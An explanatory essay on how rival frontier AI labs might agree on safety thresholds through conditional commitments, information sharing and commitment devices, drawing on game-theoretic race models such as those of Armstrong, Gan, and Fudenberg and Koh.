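# How competing AI labs could agree on safety thresholds through conditional commitments and shared information

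## What labs would agree to, and why none wants to go first

A frontier lab is a company developing AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The usual examples are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. The group changes as companies fall behind or catch up, which complicates any agreement that needs every frontier lab to take part.

In September 2026 the heads of several frontier labs said within days of one another that AI development needs to slow down. Any of them could in principle have slowed down alone, but their proposals depended on the labs acting together and, to some extent, on government regulation, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Competition had driven much of the recent progress, and the White House did not want the US to lose its edge over China. Could companies in this position agree on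 common limits by themselves, each accepting a limit only if the others do too?

### What a limit can measure

A safety threshold is a stated level of capability, risk, computing power or speed beyond which a lab must add safeguards, slow down or stop. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and each could choose what to measure. That choice matters because competitors can only hold each other to thresholds that both can observe.

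A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, because testing what a model can do is easier than estimating the harm it will cause. Testing is still difficult. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Holden Karnofsky describes an ideal experiment in which determined amateurs with basic equipment and access to the model try to make the weapon, and their results are compared with those of a control group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators use proxies, most often questions about chemistry and biology. A model may do badly on such a test only because the testers prompted it poorly, or do well because it memorised similar questions.

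A risk threshold sets a limit on the harm itself, expressed as a likelihood and a severity. Other industries routinely use such limits. American aviation rules limit the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year. Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as the more principled option and would use them to help set capability thresholds, but they think AI risk estimates are still too unreliable to determine decisions directly. They also warn that a risk threshold gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. This problem looks worse between rivals, because each lab would estimate its own risk and the others would struggle to tell whether a low estimate was honest.

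Training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, is by contrast easy to measure and to forecast before training starts, but it is only loosely related to how dangerous the model is. The European Union's AI Act puts stricter duties on companies whose general-purpose models took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train. Koessler and colleagues would use such a threshold only to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

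Labs could also agree on pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities improve, without necessarily stopping. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would measure pacing by what a company uses its computing power for. In their illustration, research on capabilities takes 66% of the total without pacing and 20% with it. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Labs would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone, so the proposal would use capability thresholds to control speed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal on Anthropic's behalf but pointed out that perplexity does not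 depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. A lab could presumably keep improving that stage without getting closer to the limit.

### Promises triggered by danger and promises triggered by rivals

Labs have mostly tied their thresholds to if-then commitments: if a model develops a certain dangerous capability, the lab will respond in a specified way, whatever its rivals do. In Karnofsky's example, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company must ensure that consumers can't easily get that help from it, and must delay deployment or development if the safeguards aren't ready. Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about when the capability will arrive, or whether it ever will, can make the same commitment, since sceptics expect it to require little more than some testing.

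A lab makes a conditional commitment when it promises to do something if its rivals do the same. Anthropic made one in June 2026, when it offered to slow down if other labs verifiably did so. Two years earlier, Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, had recommended such commitments in a post called "AI companies' commitments". His advice covered actions that would be good if all frontier labs took them but costly and ineffective for one lab to take alone. He recommended that a lab commit to act if it gets assurance that all the other frontier labs will too, and that it explain how it could get that assurance. The explanation is easy to overlook, but it matters most, because nobody can hold a lab to a promise to stop "if everyone else did" unless the lab has said what evidence would convince it.

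If-then commitments and conditional commitments are easy to confuse because both start with "if". Suppose a lab finds that its new model can do something dangerous, while a competitor already sells a model with the same ability. An if-then commitment obliges the lab to hold its model back anyway, whereas a conditional commitment lets it carry on until the competitor agrees to stop, however dangerous the model is. The first therefore puts a lab at a disadvantage when rivals ignore the danger, and the second can leave every lab waiting for the others. A lab can combine them by promising to stop at a dangerous capability provided that the others will stop there too. If all of them accept the same limit, they have a common commitment, which applies equally to every participant.

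Some promises fit neither description. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. A rival's lead triggers that promise, and the rival doesn't have to restrain itself in return. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" without attaching any condition, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would follow. So labs do sometimes go first, at least when going first doesn't mean falling behind.

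### Agreement without a regulator

"Decentralised" here means that no regulator sets the limit. Each lab announces what threshold it would accept and on what condition, and an agreement forms when the promises match. If lab A promises to hold at a certain threshold if B and C do, and B and C each make the same promise about the other two, all three promises take effect together. If C will only accept a looser threshold, A and B have to decide whether to accept it too or have no agreement.

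The European duties are law, so they apply to a company above the compute line whether or not its competitors obey them. A treaty starts from promises between states, but each state then binds its own companies. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the leaders of six technology companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, falls between a law and a voluntary agreement. A government brought the companies together, but Trump called the accord "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the accord sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. Karnofsky expects that regulators could one day enforce if-then commitments that began as voluntary ones.

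### Two games that look alike

The standard worry about slowing down is that "a rival will press ahead" (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*). How serious this is depends on what the lab itself would do if it knew the rival would hold back, a question the standard worry doesn't cover.

Take two labs, each of which can restrain itself or race. In the tables below the first number in each cell is lab A's payoff and the second is lab B's. The numbers are invented, and for most of the argument only their order matters. Here is the prisoner's dilemma:

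| | Lab B restrains | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A gets one more by racing in both cases, and B faces the same choice, so both race and end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. The temptation in the lower left cell is to free-ride, benefiting from B's restraint without holding back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls this picture a central tenet of the case for racing but disputes it, partly by arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

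Now change one payoff. Let a lab that races while its rival holds back get 2 instead of 4, perhaps because it expects that racing, even alone, could end in a disaster that would ruin it along with everyone else. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt:

| | Lab B restrains | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Lab A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A is sure that B will hold back, A prefers to hold back too (3 against 2). If A expects B to race, A prefers to race (1 against 0). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, meaning that neither lab gains by switching alone. Which one they get depends on what each expects the other to do.

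Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give a general test for such tables. Let *p* be the probability, in A's estimation, that B will restrain itself. Then A should restrain itself when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

where *a* is A's payoff when both hold back, *b* when only A does, *c* when only B does, and *d* when both race. In the assurance game the left side comes to 3*p* and the right side to *p* + 1, so restraint is the better choice once *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma the right side is 3*p* + 1, which beats 3*p* at every value of *p*. Perfect information doesn't help. If A becomes certain that B will hold back, A has merely become certain of getting 4 by racing.

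In the assurance game, the labs lack only trust, so information that supports it can be enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, something has to change the payoffs. A penalty of more than 1 for racing would do that. Repetition might too, since a lab has less to gain from a breach if it expects retaliation later. Askell and colleagues note that a repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble a stag hunt. A conditional commitment is meant to build in that retaliation. If A drops its restraint soon after B does, B gets the payoff of 4 only briefly, but A has to find out about B's breach quickly.

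Even in the friendlier game, the lab that goes first spends some time in the upper right cell, restrained while its rival races. Suppose a lab in that position loses its customers and its best researchers, so that its payoff is −2 rather than 0. Then A needs to be more than 75% confident that B will also show restraint before restraint makes sense. If each lab is only 60% confident in the other, both could prefer the agreement and still race.

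Which table describes the real labs largely depends on what they believe. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. They find that the players move from a pure race to a game of trust as the perceived cost of losing control rises relative to the advantage of winning. The same logic should apply to companies, but two labs may judge the payoffs differently. If A has the payoffs of the assurance game and B those of the prisoner's dilemma, B will race whatever A does, and A's best reply is to race as well. Accurate information about B would then only confirm to A that B will race.

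The tables also reduce restraint to a yes-or-no choice. Real labs can hold back to different degrees, break a promise unintentionally, and disagree in good faith about whether something was a breach. Askell and colleagues list these omissions as shortcomings of their analysis. Such complications are a large part of why an agreement needs more than goodwill.

### What labs might have to tell each other

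"Sharing information" covers at least six different things, and they don't push in the same direction:

- Capability levels, meaning what a lab's models can do. Rivals need these to know whether anyone has reached a threshold, but they also show who is ahead. Pachocki conceded as much when publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's.
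- Capability methods, the techniques that make models better. A rival that learns them can speed up, although there is also less to win by being first with something that everyone has.
- Safety methods. In 2023 companies promised the White House that they would share best practices and findings on how malicious users get around safeguards, as GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* recounts. This kind of sharing makes restraint cheaper for everybody.
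- Incidents, or what has gone wrong. A frightening report may persuade a rival that racing alone is worth 2 and not 4. The lab that reports it takes the embarrassment while the others get the lesson, so each has a motive to keep quiet.
- Pace. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three indicators: how much of AI research AI itself performs, how well the actions of AI agents are overseen, and where the compute goes. Openness about pace can backfire. Roussel and colleagues cite an earlier model, by Armstrong and others, in which knowing too much about a rival's progress leads players to skimp on safety.
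- Compliance, whether a lab is keeping its word. This bears directly on *p*. Checking it is verification if someone other than the lab does the checking.

Evaluators and governments have more time to prepare for a model if they hear about it before training ends instead of at release, an advantage that *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) stresses. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with employee-like access to a lab, could read the records of what the lab's computers are doing so that competitors don't have to see them. The evaluator would tell the other labs only whether the promise still holds.

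## What models of competing labs say about restraint and openness

The two-lab tables leave out how far apart the labs are in the race, how dangerous their AI systems might be and what each lab knows about the other. Some race models include these factors. In the best-known early one, teams behave most safely when they know nothing about each other or themselves, which counts against the hope that openness will calm a race.

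### Teams that know too much

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and *μ*, then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability *s*, the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

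Take a team that knows nobody's capability, including its own. If it cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, because the winner's AI works with probability *s* and the team then gets 1 rather than 1 − *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of *ε* for nothing. The gain and the cost balance at

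*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

or at total safety if the formula gives more than 1. Economists call a stable set of choices like this a Nash equilibrium. More teams and more enmity both lower safety. A large *μ* raises it, since skill then decides the race and cutting corners buys little.

Which teams cut corners depends on what they know about each other's capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks and strong ones are careful, because a team with capability *x* picks a safety level of *s* = *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1). If all capabilities are public, the leader bases its safety level on its lead over the runner-up, *Δ*, and picks *s* = *Δ*/*e*. A leader with a very close rival therefore drops nearly all its precautions.

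For two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, these formulas give a probability of disaster of zero when no team knows any team's capability, 33% when each team knows only its own (secrecy), and 42% when all capabilities are public. But with *e* and *μ* both at 0.5, the three figures are 50%, 78% and 67%, so publicity is safer than secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues explain that under secrecy a winner is reckless only if it is weak, which means every other team was weak too, and that becomes very unlikely as *μ* grows. When capabilities are public, one close runner-up is enough to make the winner reckless.

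Ignorance gives the best result in both examples, but labs can no longer choose it. In 2013 it was reasonable to assume that AI researchers did not know their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Labs now measure their models constantly, so the practical comparison is between keeping capabilities secret and making them public. The results also depend heavily on the assumptions that the top scorer always wins and that each team chooses its safety level once, with no chance to respond to the others.

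### When a small lead decides the race

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states, rather than companies, in which the one that is behind can still win by luck. If one side leads by *d* in performance, its odds of winning are exp(*md*) to 1, where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning at *m* = 2, 65% at *m* = 6 and 88% at *m* = 20.

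Publishing capabilities has two opposite effects. States that discover a wide gap between them compete less, because the laggard gains little by cutting corners, but states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. Which effect dominates depends on *m*, which measures how decisive a small lead is. When a tiny lead decides the race, close rivals sacrifice almost anything for it, so public information is more dangerous than private. If it matters little, rivals who know they are close both become careful, while under secrecy a weak state may still take risks because it fears being behind. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, publishing becomes more dangerous than secrecy once *m* passes 6.

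Their best historical illustration is the missile race of the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were producing missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By the time Washington discovered its mistake in 1961, the US had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. Credible disclosure might have prevented that race. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, started the space race by showing the US that its rival was just ahead. These cases show how the mechanism could work, but they don't test it, because the modellers picked them.

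Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one and developers know what their effort will achieve. Training the next version of a language model seems to fit that description, so frontier labs may be in a decisive race. But customers can switch to whichever model comes out a few months later, so a small lead in capability may bring little commercial advantage. We can't tell from the theory which consideration matters more.

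In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. In an extension where the loser's tests are dangerous too, each side keeps less of the benefit of its own caution, so both invest less in safety and risk rises, whatever they know about each other. The extension looks more realistic for AI labs, since any frontier lab could presumably lose control of a model, whether or not it is ahead.

### What a month of delay is worth

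In the models so far, the players choose how careful to be, while *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, examines how fast they choose to go. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each lab divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. Gan fixes the safety share at 5% and lets each lab choose how much goes to capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake.

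The danger rises with capability and the speed of change, and falls as safety knowledge builds up. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%. Delay therefore reduces the danger by letting labs learn more before they reach each dangerous level, but it also adds to the danger because they spend longer at each level.

Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, *V*, which is how much cumulative hazard falls when a lab's takeoff lasts one month longer. Cumulative hazard, *H*, is the danger added up over the whole period. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*), so an *H* of 1.39 means a 75% probability of catastrophe. If *V* is 1% a month, another month of delay lowers *H* by 0.01.

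Suppose one of *N* level labs considers a month's delay. Its own models carry one *N*th of the industry's hazard, so its delay saves *V*/*N*. It loses *r*, the monthly discount rate, by being paid later. It also falls behind in the contest for a commercial prize, in which each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by exp(*κ*). The lab's chance of winning is 1/*N*, and a month's delay lowers that chance by *κ* × (1/*N*) × (1 − 1/*N*). If *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake in the industry, the prize is worth *Nπ* times what one lab expects to get. Multiplying the two gives a loss of *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*. The lab accepts the delay if

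*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*

and multiplying through by *N* gives what Gan calls the racing hurdle:

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

A common rule commits every lab to the same research share, so they all delay together. The delay then saves all of *V*, and somebody still wins the prize. The only drawback is discounting, so the labs accept the month's delay if *V* ≥ *r*.

Gan's baseline has three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a *κ* of 7.5% a month and a *π* of one half. The racing hurdle is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month. The hurdle under a common rule is 0.25%. A racing lab, in other words, turns down any month of delay that isn't 33 times as valuable as the industry as a whole would require. These are the outcomes:

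| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A slowdown capped at one year, which is probably closer to what governments and shareholders would accept, achieves only about two fifths of the risk reduction the labs would want if they could choose freely.

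In the model, takeoff finishes in under six years even when only 0.06% of computing power goes to research, because computing power doubles every six months. After 69 months it has grown nearly 3,000-fold, so 0.06% of it is more than three times what a racing lab used for research at the start. Takeoff on this slow path would take much longer if chips became scarce.

### Which of these results survive other inputs

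Gan presents the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed the 50% research share and solved for the *κ* that would make labs choose it. The 8.3% therefore follows from assuming that labs race that hard and doesn't measure how strongly real labs compete.

The sizes of these effects depend heavily on the inputs. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, about seven times the common rule's hurdle, and a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%. If the racing takeoff lasts 36 months, the common rule lengthens it to 84 months and leaves a 4% risk. The calibration fails when takeoff takes less than about 13 months or the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%, because no value of *κ* then makes labs settle on a 50% research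 share.

That last limit is uncomfortable because surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median probabilities of 5 to 10%. The figures aren't quite comparable, since Gan's assumes a takeoff at full speed. But if the danger is that low, discounting and each lab's partial view of the hazard are enough to push labs past 50% and explain the race, even without a prize for winning.

The direction of the effect is much more robust. Racing labs go faster than they would jointly choose in all the cases Gan reports, and removing the prize closes between 69% and 96% of the gap in risk when one input changes at a time. But the prize's share of the gap depends on the order in which Gan makes two changes. If Gan first makes each lab count all the hazard from its own research and then removes the prize, the prize accounts for 39% of the gap in the baseline. Averaged over both orders, it accounts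 for about 65% of the gap in the 75% scenario and 44% in the 25% scenario. The model is good evidence that competition for the prize speeds labs up, but weaker evidence that it is the main reason they go too fast.

The whole case for slowing down also depends on the assumption that waiting makes later models safer. If labs learned nothing from safety research, *V* would be negative at every speed in Gan's calibration. Delay would only prolong the exposure, so neither a racing lab nor labs setting a common rule would choose it.

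### When one lab slows down alone

Gan also holds one lab at a low research share and lets its two rivals respond:

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk with one restrained lab | Risk if all three adopt that share | Part of the full benefit that one lab achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

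Restraint by a single company still helps here, since a fall from 75% to 57% is large. Most of the fall comes from that company's own models becoming less dangerous. If its rivals had not slowed at all, Gan's formula would give 61%, so their slowing accounts for only about four points. They slow because, once one company stops competing for the lead, each gains slightly less from a head start over the other.

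Rivals could also speed up. When labs start level, a small act of restraint makes rivals slow down only if the prize is large compared with the rest of each lab's value. With three labs, it must be more than three times as large. Gan's baseline is exactly at that threshold, and the table on restraint covers only this baseline, so its percentages are among the less secure numbers in the paper.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about one lab slowing down first. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and commitment devices can improve the outcome in some conditions. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three work, competitors should respond to one firm's credible commitment by slowing down too, which can leave all the firms better off. The commitment has to be credible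 because a rival that suspects the slowdown is temporary has no reason to follow.

Fudenberg and Koh show how much depends on what the rival does next. In their model, two firms choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety line, which represents progress in alignment research or in society's preparedness, rises at a constant speed *g*. (They call it a safety threshold, but it is a feature of the world that no lab announces.) There is no danger while the more advanced firm is on or below the line. Above it, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's.

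If both firms are on the line and then race instead of keeping to it, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). When the hazard from racing is lower than that, the firms are better off racing together, and no permanent agreement to pace is stable. The firms then face no dilemma, but everyone else still bears the risk. When the hazard is higher than (1 − *g*)*α*, a leading firm gains by slowing down at least briefly, even against a rival that never will, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between these two limits, both racing and pacing are stable, as in the assurance game. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

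In one example, the hazard is 0.9 and a firm with a small lead slows down to let its rival catch up. If the rival then paces as well, both stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader ends up with 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have earned had it never slowed. The parameters are invented, so the small loss may mean little, but the example shows that a failed attempt at restraint need not be ruinous. If safety is far behind the firms, however, the leader races forever because waiting for safety to catch up would cost too much.

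### More labs, harder races

An agreement usually has to include every frontier lab, so it gets harder to reach as their number grows. In the models, having more labs also makes each one race harder until they agree. In Gan's baseline, the racing hurdle is 5.0% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. Two labs put 11% of their compute into capability research and face a 53% risk, while four put in 95%, the most the model allows, and face an 81% risk.

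Those figures assume that when every lab chooses a given research share, the industry's total hazard is the same however many labs there are. If each new lab instead adds its own hazard, individual labs may slow down as more join, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams always raise the danger when capabilities are public, but can lower it when capabilities are secret, because with more teams a weak and reckless one is less likely to come first.

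In Gan's experiment, each lab keeps its own computing power as others join. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead divide a fixed pool of resources among the firms and find that adding firms shifts resources towards speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect achieving artificial general intelligence to do them more harm than good. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda says this happens because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. This would explain how an executive can sincerely warn about the technology and keep building it, and it suggests that such an executive would welcome a limit that applied to everyone.

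Giving each firm more resources always makes the technology arrive sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, more resources can make the outcome safer, because firms can put them into safety as well as speed. In that case, restricting compute is not obviously the cautious policy.

### Publishing capability methods

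Gan shows that if every lab published all its capability findings immediately, the incentive to race would disappear. All the labs would work from the same frontier, so one lab's extra research would bring every lab's arrival forward equally and give it no head start. That research would also raise the hazard for the whole shared frontier, so the lab could no longer treat most of the danger as somebody else's. Its hurdle would fall from *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* to *r*, as under a common rule, without the labs having to agree on a speed. Removing the prize alone would lower the hurdle only to *Nr*.

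Real releases fall short of this in three ways. If a lab delays publishing its findings, it keeps its head start until they come out. A lab also has a reason to speed up any research it keeps private. Finally, foreign rivals can read the publications, which Gan's model leaves out.

There are other reasons for caution. Gan treats the danger as misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, so the model leaves out the risk that a terrorist uses a published method. It also gives every lab the same computing power, whereas a real lab with more chips could presumably get more out of the same published method and stay ahead. Partial openness may even be worse than none if it lets a fourth lab join a race whose leaders keep their best ideas to themselves. Gan doesn't model that case, but the figures for three and four labs suggest that it could be worse.

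### Disclosing safety work

Outsiders can check how much a lab does for safety without learning anything that helps a competitor, so this kind of openness is much easier to get. The White House Accord provides for it through safety controls and audits that let each company decide how fast to move. Gan finds that this arrangement lowers risk but doesn't slow the race, since each lab still gains as much from being early.

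Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute to see how much audits could achieve. Racing labs respond by raising their capability research from 50% to 75%, which leaves nothing for customers, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. The same safety share under a common rule on speed would reduce it to 4.1%. The labs' response is extreme partly because their payoffs don't include revenue from customers. A real company needs that revenue to pay for its chips, so it couldn't do this and might offset less of the safety gain.

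Sharing safety methods works somewhat differently, because it makes each hour of safety research more productive. The models seem to give conflicting results on the effect of this. In Gan's model, labs respond to more productive safety research by speeding up, which loses between 26% and 34% of the gain. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain. The results differ because restraint means something different in each model. Gan's labs are already in danger and slow down to reduce it, so they see less point in waiting once there is less danger left. Fudenberg and Koh's firms stay below a line to remain safe, and they give up less growth when that line rises faster. Better safety research doesn't end racing by itself in either model, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, the racing equilibrium can survive even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities.

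### Disclosing capability levels

To model a lab that hides how capable its internal models are until it deploys them, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, *L*, before a rival can see what a firm has built. A firm that cheats on a pacing arrangement can race unseen during the lag and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). That lead is permanent, even though the rival starts racing too once it notices.

Whether this breaks the arrangement depends on how dangerous the technology is. When the hazard is low, pacing fails however short the lag is. When it is high enough, pacing survives any lag, because firms hold back to protect their own future profits. In between, pacing survives only if firms find out about cheating soon enough, and the longest workable lag grows with the hazard. Using the values from the example above, with a constant hazard, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a longest lag of zero when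 the hazard is 0.5, about 0.2 units of time when it is 0.7 and about 0.6 when it is 0.9. Embedded evaluators, who would see internal models before deployment, could shorten the lag, and Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms may gain by committing to such openness.

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, finds nearly the opposite of this result, most clearly for close rivals. In that paper, close rivals drop their precautions once they learn how close they are. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, they are the ones most able to coordinate their pace. The difference is in what players can do with the information. Armstrong's teams see the gap and then make a single choice that no rival can respond to, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other and can retaliate, as conditional commitments require.

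From a single set of published benchmark scores, rivals may learn mainly that the race is close, while continuous access gives them time to react. Emery-Xu and colleagues list agreements among the things their model omits and expect information to play a different role there, and Armstrong and colleagues warn in a footnote that secrecy can get in the way of trust. So the early result is a good argument against publishing scores without an agreement, but not against monitoring compliance with one.

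### News about the danger itself

A lab can also disclose how dangerous its technology is turning out to be, for instance by reporting an incident. The models agree that greater danger favors restraint, or at least does not weaken it. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that players take at least as much care when a disaster would harm them more. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher hazard makes pacing easier to sustain and racing harder. In Gan's model, the value of a month at a given research share rises with the total hazard, so a lab that learned its AI models were more dangerous than it thought would have more reason to wait.

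Conversely, a lab that publishes convincing evidence that its AI systems are safe gives its competitors a reason to hurry. Unlike real labs, the players in each of these models of competition share the same view of the danger.

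## When a promise to act only if others do can work

Suppose the labs do share one view of the danger, and each promises to slow down if the others do. They all keep their promises if they all slow down, but also if none of them does, because the condition is never met. Anthropic's June 2026 offer to slow down if other labs verifiably did so has this weakness. If every rival had made the same offer, they could all have continued at full speed without breaking a promise.

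Conditional promises can also contradict each other. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of two retailers that both advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. They can't both keep their promises, because each price would have to be lower than the other.

Labs can avoid both problems by making their promises depend on something that is already on record when the time comes to act. A common start date helps. For example, three labs could each sign the sentence "If all three of us have signed this by March 1, I will stop training on March 1." If all three sign in time, each lab must stop on March 1 or break its promise. Signing is also safe, because a lab doesn't have to stop if either rival refuses to sign.

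*Boomerang*, an online proposal for a commitment protocol, adds a compulsory delay during which no commitment binds. When the delay ends, each party confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can base that decision on what others have already decided. The delay is meant to discourage parties from rushing to commit first, because a lab that irrevocably commits to two months of extra testing and no more effectively sets the limit for everyone who needs its cooperation.

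The labs also have to decide how many signatures are enough. If they require all of them, any lab can block the agreement, but if they require fewer, a lab can stay out and free-ride, which may drive away others that would have cooperated. In *Global Carbon Pricing*, Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft (2017) describe ten countries, of which only one wants to free-ride. Of the other nine, one tolerates no defectors, another tolerates one, and so on up to eight. The free-rider defects, so the least tolerant country leaves. That makes two defectors, which is too many for the next country, and this continues until every country has left. But if the least tolerant country tolerated one defector, all nine would stay. In this example, a rule that the agreement starts with nine signatures out of ten would work if that country accepted it.

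### Promises that read other promises

A promise can also depend on the wording of the other promises. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, worked this out for computer programs. Two players face a prisoner's dilemma once, with no later rounds. Instead of choosing an action, each submits a program that will choose for it, and each program can read the other's text. Both submit this one:

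> If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

The program avoids the circularity because it compares two files and doesn't need to predict what the other program will do. In the prisoner's dilemma between labs, each lab gets 3 if both show restraint, 1 if both race, and 4 if it races while the other shows restraint. If both submit the program above, they get 3 each. If one submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the lab that switched gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even if the players never meet again.

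Tennenholtz's general theorem covers any finite game with any number of players. A player's floor is the highest payoff it can get when all the others act to minimize its payoff. If the players could produce an outcome by choosing their strategies independently, and it gives each of them at least their floor, then some program makes that outcome an equilibrium. Every player submits the same program text, which carries out the agreed plan if all the submitted texts match. If one player submits a different text, the others' programs keep that player's payoff from exceeding its floor.

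Kalai and colleagues prove a more complete version for two players and say that the same technique extends to more. They replace programs with "commitment devices", which can be contracts, newspaper advertisements or lawyers. In one example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Each spouse does at least as well with the flexible lawyer, whichever type the other hires. The device has to respond to the other side's device, here the type of lawyer, not to the resulting action. That is also why a shop can safely promise to match any *posted* price. In the theorem, either player can decline to use a device and play the original game.

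Their version also lets the players draw lots. Suppose two labs have agreed to a pause, and whichever releases first afterwards will take most of the market. Each lab could put the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope. One lab goes first if the numbers match, and the other goes first if they differ. A lab that picks its number at random has an even chance of going first whatever its rival writes, so the labs can decide fairly without a referee to flip a coin.

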